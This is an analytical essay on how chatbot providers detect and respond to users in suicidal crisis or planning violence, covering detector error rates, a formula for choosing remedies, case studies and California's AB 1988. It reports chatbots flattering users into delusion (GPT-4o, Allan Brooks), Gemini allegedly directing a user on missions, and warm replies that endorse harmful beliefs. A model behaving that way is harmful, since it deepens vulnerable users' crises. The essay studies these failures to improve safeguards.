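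This is harsher than Pornhub's approach, because even the first warning comes with a suspension. The day's break makes the warning hard to dismiss with a click and stops the user from immediately trying again with different words. Users may also take the warning more seriously because OpenAI has their account details, while many Pornhub visitors never log in. But a suspended user can open another company's chatbot within a minute. Keeping the support available is therefore important, since people may be most willing to talk when they have just been caught.

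Removing the conversation may make an appeal harder, because the user needs to know what set off the suspension. Goldman mentions a related problem on social platforms, where removing abusive posts can destroy the victim's evidence. OpenAI could avoid this by closing the chat to new messages and keeping a secure copy for appeals and investigators.

False positives in this area can be especially cruel. A woman who describes how an uncle abused her when she was nine may use many of the same words as an offender. This may be the first time she has told anyone, and it would be terrible to respond by accusing her and suspending her for a day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when users disclose abuse. Until a system can reliably recognise a disclosure, a human should check doubtful cases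 before the suspension starts.

In OpenAI's tests, its new software for detecting child sexual abuse images flagged 48% fewer images than existing tools while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. In a hypothetical example where the existing tools flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 and still find about 100, raising the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19%. The tool gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

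Results from early adopters show why the reviewers are still necessary. At fal, which hosts AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Banning everyone flagged would have removed four times as many people, though some of the other cases may have been real violations that deserved a lesser penalty.

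The ChatGPT sequence is a few weeks old, and OpenAI has not published results. The company could learn more than the Pornhub evaluation did by randomly varying the wording of the warning and how it offers help, then comparing how many people try again and how many contact a counsellor. Leaving some users with no warning would be hard to justify.

### A private chat has no audience

Much of what a social platform gains from a ban comes from protecting other people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver et al., 2021) examined the bans of three prominent figures, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Afterwards, Twitter users talked about the three men much less, and the men's supporters became less active and somewhat less toxic. The bans could do some good even if the men didn't change.

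A private chat has no other readers to protect, so banning the user can help only by denying them something useful for an attack, interrupting a harmful habit or making them reconsider. A provider should be able to say which of these effects it expects. The expected effect is clear when a man asks ChatGPT to help plan a shooting, but much less clear when a lonely man writes angry monologues and never asks for anything practical.

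Users banned from a chatbot can also switch to a competitor more easily than Reddit users can change platforms, because a chatbot doesn't depend on an audience. People who leave Reddit lose theirs, which helps to explain why the communities shrank when they moved. The exception is someone attached to a particular chatbot, who will find the move painful and may also be the person a ban hurts most.

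### The service writes half of the conversation

Facebook can judge a post by its text because the user wrote all of it, though Facebook's recommendations may have encouraged them. In a chat, the user is responding to the model, which may have fuelled their anger, as GPT-4o did after the April 2025 update.

A strike system that reads only the user's messages would miss this. Braithwaite's pyramid doesn't allow for it either, because it assumes the regulator and the offender are different parties.

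Facebook can remove a user's angry post but can't write a better one for them. A chatbot provider's model writes half of the conversation, so the provider can change what the model says next. The provider therefore has less need to punish the user, and less excuse for doing so before trying that.

### A distressed user is not an offender

Warnings and strikes are meant to make people stop what they are doing. That is the right aim for harassment, but when someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the provider should want them to keep talking, preferably to a human as well.

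Since 2012, the blogging site Tumblr has shown public service announcements next to searches about self-harm and eating disorders. Goldman classes these announcements as adding a different perspective rather than as a penalty. A chatbot does much the same when it shows a helpline message.

A provider can still count incidents, as a strike system does. A rising count can justify suspending a user who threatens others, but a user in despair should get more help as the count rises and keep their account throughout.

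## Comparing the remedies: detection errors, evasion and harm to users

Before a provider can offer a user more help or impose a penalty, it has to decide who is in danger, and it will misjudge some people. ChatGPT has so many users that even a small error rate can produce millions of mistakes a week, so a provider needs to know how often its flags are right before it chooses a remedy.

### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

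In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was 1.2 million people (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). By September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, 1.8 million people now have such conversations each week.

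| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

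Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI gave no such estimate for users who may harm somebody else.

The company warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. If its method wrongly counted 1 in 2,000 ordinary users as suicidal, those mistakes would make up a third of the 0.15%. The method also can't count people who hide their plans. Most of the 1.8 million presumably won't attempt suicide this week.

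### What a small error rate does at this scale

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The share of flags that are right is:

correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false positives)

The detectors below are invented. Each catches 90% of the people in danger, but they differ in how often they wrongly flag everyone else.

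| | Suicidal signs, cruder detector | Suicidal signs, better detector | A danger found in one user per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in danger each week | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 1,200 |
| People in danger whom it flags | 1.62 million | 1.62 million | 1,080 |
| Share of everyone else wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People wrongly flagged | 12 million | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 57% | about 0.9% |

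The case in the last column is the closest to planned mass violence. Its detector wrongly flags one hundredth as many harmless users as the cruder suicide detector, but more than 99% of its flags are still wrong because the danger is so rare.

Errors also build up over time. If the cruder detector's mistakes fell at random, about 41% of harmless users would get at least one false flag in a year, compared with 5% for the better one. In practice, the mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write crime fiction or often talk about a past depression.

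Human review can remove many of these errors, but it can require a large staff. If each flag takes five minutes to review and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the cruder suicide detector would need about 28,000 reviewers and the better one about 5,900. The violence detector would need only about 250. A large company can afford that many, but it is far more than the "tiny group" that Pulitzer Center describes at OpenAI.

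Suppose those 250 reviewers confirm 90% of the real threats and mistakenly confirm 1% of the false ones. They would confirm 972 real threats and 1,200 false ones, so about 45% of the confirmed cases would be real, up from 0.9% before review. They would also miss another 108 real threats. This works only if reviewers notice things that the software doesn't. If both misclassify a chapter of a thriller as a confession, the review adds little.

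### The error rates nobody has published

OpenAI explains this trade-off but does not publish error rates for the systems that detect people in crisis. In an OpenAI test using conversations chosen for their difficulty, 91% of replies met the company's standards. ABC7 Bay Area misread this result when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. The remaining 9% does not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use or how many people the software overlooks.

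Hanson knows of no accurate, validated way to predict suicidal intent at scale outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum). Several states now require chatbot companies to use "evidence-based methods" for detection, though the evidence may not exist yet.

*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) reports figures for SLIP, a system Kim built for a Korean diary app. For each entry, SLIP either does not intervene, checks in gently with the user, or offers crisis resources and alerts the app's staff. Kim tested it on 91 diary entries by five invented people. It raised no false alarms on ten entries by one of them, who was healthy, busy and excited about a project.

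Ten harmless entries can't establish a low error rate, because a system that wrongly flags a quarter of such entries would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless entries with no mistakes. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

SLIP's misses are more informative. Another invented diarist slept two to four hours a night, spent impulsively, stopped taking medication and made grandiose plans. SLIP did not intervene on any of the eight days, partly because Kim had designed it not to treat high energy as an illness. After Kim added specific warning signs, GPT-5 flagged six of the eight days and raised no new false alarms on the healthy diarist. That is encouraging, but the original version would have overlooked a user like Allan Brooks, who was sleeping little and thrilled with his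 discovery.

For ChatGPT, the best available evidence of missed cases is the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, in which parental alerts failed on more than a dozen accounts. Chakarian (2026) also reported the failure in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. If the system caught a quarter of such cases, it would have only about a 3% chance of missing 12 in a row. This calculation is rough because the accounts were new and the same group ran all the tests, but it suggests that the 90% in the invented examples is too high.

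### A rule for choosing a remedy

A provider can compare remedies with three quantities. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the remedy's net benefit if it is, and C the remedy's cost if it is not. The remedy is better than doing nothing when:

pB > (1 − p)C

A provider usually has a milder remedy available, so it should compare a stronger remedy with that one instead of with doing nothing. Remedy 2 is better than the milder remedy 1 when:

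p(B₂ − B₁) > (1 − p)(C₂ − C₁)

The left side is the extra good that the stronger remedy does if the danger is real, and the right side is the extra damage if it isn't.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that asking a kind question and giving a helpline number does 10 units of good if the user is in danger and 0.1 units of harm if not. Alerting a relative without the user's consent does 30 units of good or 20 units of harm. The question is worth asking when the probability of danger is above about 1%, and the alert is better than doing nothing above 40%. Compared with the question, the alert adds 20 units of good if the user is in danger and 19.9 units of harm if not, so it is the better choice only above about 50% (19.9 ÷ 39.9). Between 40% and 50%, a manager who considers only whether the alert would do more good than harm will choose the wrong remedy.

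With the cruder suicide detector, p is 12%, and the expected value is about +1.1 for the question and −14 for the alert. With the better detector, p is 57%, and the alert has the higher expected value, about +8.5 compared with +5.7 for the question. Because a better detector can justify a remedy that would be reckless with a worse one, a provider that buys better software or hires more reviewers should also revisit its remedies.

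The values of B and C have to change with the danger. If a police referral could prevent several murders, its benefit might be 1,000 instead of 30, and the threshold for choosing it over the milder remedy would drop to about 2%. The violence detector's raw flags, at 0.9%, are still below that threshold, while the cases its reviewers confirm, at 45%, are far above it. This is a good argument for having a person review flags before they go to the police, even when lives are at stake.

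The rule also implies that a remedy needs little evidence if it barely inconveniences users. In March 2025, OpenAI and a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on heavy ChatGPT users, and safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Khaleej Times reports that some people at the company thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. Brooks began his three weeks with ChatGPT that May. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but weak evidence was enough to try a break reminder, because it delays a user in a harmless conversation by only a second or two.

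### When being certain doesn't help

B is a net benefit, so it can be negative. Let H be the harm that threatens the person or their victim, q the chance that the remedy prevents it, and D the damage the remedy does to someone who really is in danger:

B = qH − D

Suspending a suicidal user's account has a q close to zero, because losing ChatGPT doesn't make anyone less suicidal. D may be large. If B is negative, pB − (1 − p)C is negative for every value of p, including 100%. A better detector would then help the provider apply the remedy to the right people, but the remedy would still do more harm than good.

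Some evidence suggests that losing a chatbot can do this kind of damage. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a Stanford study in which some users of the companion app Replika said it had helped them avoid suicide. They were judging their own experience with an older product, so the study can't show how many would have died without it. Still, a provider that cuts off suicidal users should have some evidence that doing so helps them, and no provider has published any.

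A reply can have a negative B too. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in crisis. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply, yet their rates of high-intensity harm were 8–12% and 10–23%, respectively. The paper also found that offering crisis resources does not make up for endorsing a harmful belief in the same reply. Many of the harmful replies were warm. A provider that counts every reply with a helpline number as a success will overestimate B.

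Evasion lowers q but does not always lower C by as much. Ending a chat does little good and little harm, because dangerous and harmless users can both open another in a second. A ban is worse in this respect, because a determined attacker may open a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, while a wrongly banned novelist is more likely to obey the rules and lose her work. The ban then has less benefit but still does nearly all of its harm to harmless users.

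### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A referral may protect a stranger by harming an innocent user, and many people think an innocent person has a right not to be reported on thin evidence, even if reporting them would reduce total harm. A provider can respect that by setting a minimum p for bans and referrals and not acting below it, even when the rule favours acting. It also needs to give reasons and hear appeals, because good results on average don't justify the harm to someone who was wrongly accused.

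Error rates can also differ between languages and groups. In Kim's diary app, a cheerful entry set off a child abuse alert because the Korean for "according to one's philosophy" contains the letters of the word for abuse. A second check cancelled the alert. A provider that tests its detector mostly in English may have a low average error rate but a very high one for Korean speakers, so it should measure C and the error rate separately for each language and group.

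Privacy is also missing, because C counts only the harm to people the system wrongly flags. Scanning intrudes on all 1.2 billion users, whether or not it flags them. Hanson points out that inferring a user's mental state from a chat can create health data that laws in Washington and Connecticut protect. The provider has to weigh this loss of privacy before it switches on a detector.

The rule also treats p as fixed, although a provider can often find out more. Suppose the chatbot asks each person in the cruder detector's 12% group directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. If 60% of those in danger say yes and 1% of the others do (these figures are also invented), p rises to about 89% for people who say yes and falls to about 5% for those who say no. Asking therefore separates most of the people who need urgent help from those who need a lighter response. Direct questions would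 work much less well with a potential attacker.

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a chatbot design in which a gate checks the nature, context and immediacy of a warning sign before the system escalates. Treating an ambiguous sign as a confirmed risk without asking for clarification counts as an error. Reviewers can therefore mark a chatbot down for overreacting as well as for doing too little, while a test that counts only missed crises can't detect overreaction.

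Finally, the rule leaves out what a provider can learn from outcomes. Providers rarely find out what happened to the people they flagged, so their values for p, B and C are guesses. They need to track those outcomes. They also need staff to check a random sample of the conversations that the software did not flag, because without it they can't know how many people they miss.

### The cases side by side

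| Case | Source of danger | Level chosen | What it missed | Who bore the cost | How users evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | His despair, allegedly made worse by ChatGPT | Reply | A pattern over months, which no person reviewed | Raine and his family | By writing again in the same session |
| Allan Brooks | ChatGPT's flattery | None by OpenAI during the spiral; Brooks turned to a fresh chatbot himself | His lost sleep, skipped meals and calls to security agencies | Brooks | A user can carry the delusion into a new chat |
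| Claude's ended chats | Abuse of the model, or persistent harmful requests | Conversation | Polite users who are deluded or violent | Users whose chats end by mistake | By opening a new chat or editing an old message |
| Tumbler Ridge | The user's intent to harm others | Account | The people in danger, whom nobody warned | The victims and their families | By opening a second account |
| GPT-4o | The model's flattery | Model | Flattery in the version that OpenAI restored, and users who had already acted on bad advice | Users harmed before the fix, and those attached to the old model | By building their own versions of GPT-4o |
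| Character.AI | Long hours and attachment among teenagers | All accounts of users under 18 | Adults with the same problem | Teenagers who used the app harmlessly | By giving a false age |

In the three cases where a particular person came to harm, OpenAI had the warning signs or the means to find them. Its software flagged hundreds of Raine's messages, its staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats, and its classifiers would have picked up the flattery in Brooks's transcript. Better detection alone would not have helped Raine or the people in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had no suitable next step for Raine and chose not to take the one it had for the attacker.

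Lawsuits and newspapers provide a biased sample, though, because they bring out cases in which someone was hurt and a company had missed a warning. A woman who stops confiding in anyone after the system wrongly flags her rarely makes the news. A provider that learns only from such cases will keep lowering its thresholds and hear little about the harm this does.

The cases differ most in whether the remedy was too weak or applied in the wrong place. Raine's case needed escalation from the chatbot's reply to a person. The Tumbler Ridge ban was already severe, and making it permanent, faster or harder to evade would still have left the students unaware of the danger. OpenAI could have ended a million GPT-4o chats, and the model would still have flattered people. A provider whose remedy is failing should therefore first check whether the remedy acts on the source of the danger, and only then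 make it stricter.

A higher-level remedy is not always better. Retraining ChatGPT after Tumbler Ridge might make it less useful to the next attacker, but even perfect refusals would not alert anyone to a user who wants to shoot people.

### Combining remedies

Several cases needed more than one remedy. The Raine case needed a firmer model and a human reviewer, the Brooks case needed a new session and a safety summary, and the Tumbler Ridge case needed a referral as well as the ban.

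One step in such a package can reduce the benefit of another. If police have already taken a man's guns, banning his account adds less benefit than it would have on its own. The provider should use the second formula again and count only what each extra step contributes. The order of the steps also matters. The provider can no longer see what a violent user writes after banning him, so it should decide on the ban and the referral together.

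Some dangers come from both the user and the model. *AB 1988* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. He had developed a romantic and delusional relationship with Google's Gemini, which allegedly sent him on missions. On one he was armed and close to carrying out a mass attack. If that is accurate, continuing the same session would have increased the danger, but closing it would have left him alone, armed and still delusional. Google would have needed to replace the model's replies and bring in a human at the same time.

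### California's proposal for a pause

Nearly a dozen US states have recently passed laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, but according to Hanson none sets a threshold for ending a conversation. AB 1988, a California bill known as the PAUSE Act, would come close to setting one. It would cover any statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged in context and not by keywords alone.

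After the first such statement, the chatbot must acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support and show the 988 crisis line. It must also warn them that a second statement within 72 hours will trigger a pause. The chatbot then can't continue the conversation until a human moderator has read the statements in context, chosen a response and recorded the reason. The company may not call the pause a punishment or tell the user how risky it thinks they are.

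Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, argues that chatbots aren't equipped to care for people in crisis. The bill's rationale for a pause is that it interrupts rumination (going over the same painful thoughts) and gives the person a chance to contact a human. The committee recorded opposition only from a broadband industry group, which thought the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad.

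OpenAI's software flagged Adam Raine's messages so often that he seems almost certain to have made a second qualifying statement within 72 hours. Under the bill, a person would then have had to read his chats weeks, and possibly months, before he died. But the bill does not say what the moderator must do next. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) reads it as requiring a company's policy to cover suspending accounts and notifying contacts or authorities, but that would not require the company to do either in a particular case.

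The pause itself is harder to defend. It might have been better than the replies that the Raine family quotes, but it would be worse than a careful model that keeps talking with a frightened person. A crisis counsellor may also interrupt a caller's rumination, but does it by talking to them. The bill sets no deadline for the review, so someone who writes at night might have to wait until the office opens.

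Users also learn from the warning exactly what will stop the conversation. Someone who depends on the chatbot may respond by hiding their second suicidal thought or taking it to another service. The original bill provided for a milder response, an automatic 20-minute pause, but no human review. The April 2026 amendment added human review but removed the time limit.

The bill would have done nothing for Brooks, because he never expressed a wish to hurt anyone. It would also have done little in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker might have received a warning and a pause. OpenAI's staff did review that account, and the bill would have let the company apply the same threshold and reach the same decision.

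Moderators can manage the number of reviews only if the detector is good. Suppose a provider applied the bill to all 1.2 billion users with the cruder suicide detector, and one flagged user in ten was flagged again within 72 hours. The provider would pause about 1.4 million people a week, most of them not in danger, and would need about 2,800 full-time moderators.

A better version would keep the human review but let the chatbot keep talking to users who may harm themselves. The chatbot could follow stricter instructions while a moderator reviews the chat within an hour, the target OpenAI already has for its trusted contact alerts. For threats to others, the provider might still restrict what the model will discuss during the review.

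The Assembly passed the bill, but its author, Gail Pellerin, had the Senate committee hearing cancelled three times in June, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill was still in the Senate on 3 July. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed other bills in September to protect children online, including one that limits chatbot sessions. Because those laws are meant for children, they would not have helped Brooks.

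### Two other graded designs

SLIP, Kim's system for the diary app, also escalates over time. It gives its strongest response after three days in a row, or five days in a week, with at least a gentle check-in. This would probably have flagged Raine early. But at that stage the user sees only crisis resources, which ChatGPT had already given Raine many times, so the outcome would have depended on what the app's staff did with the alert.

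The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* presents a framework for violence that separates what a provider does itself from what it tells the police. Human reviewers would refer threats to the police if they are credible, specific and imminent. The provider would use its own judgement about chats that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some of those users to 988. It would have to publish and follow its policy, but would have no general duty to monitor conversations.

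That last limit protects privacy, and a published policy would let outsiders see where the threshold lies. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 required credible and imminent planning. This one is stricter because the threat must also be specific. If OpenAI was right that the Tumbler Ridge chats didn't meet its own standard, they wouldn't have met this one either. The decision would have been left to OpenAI, which had already chosen to close the account and tell no one else.
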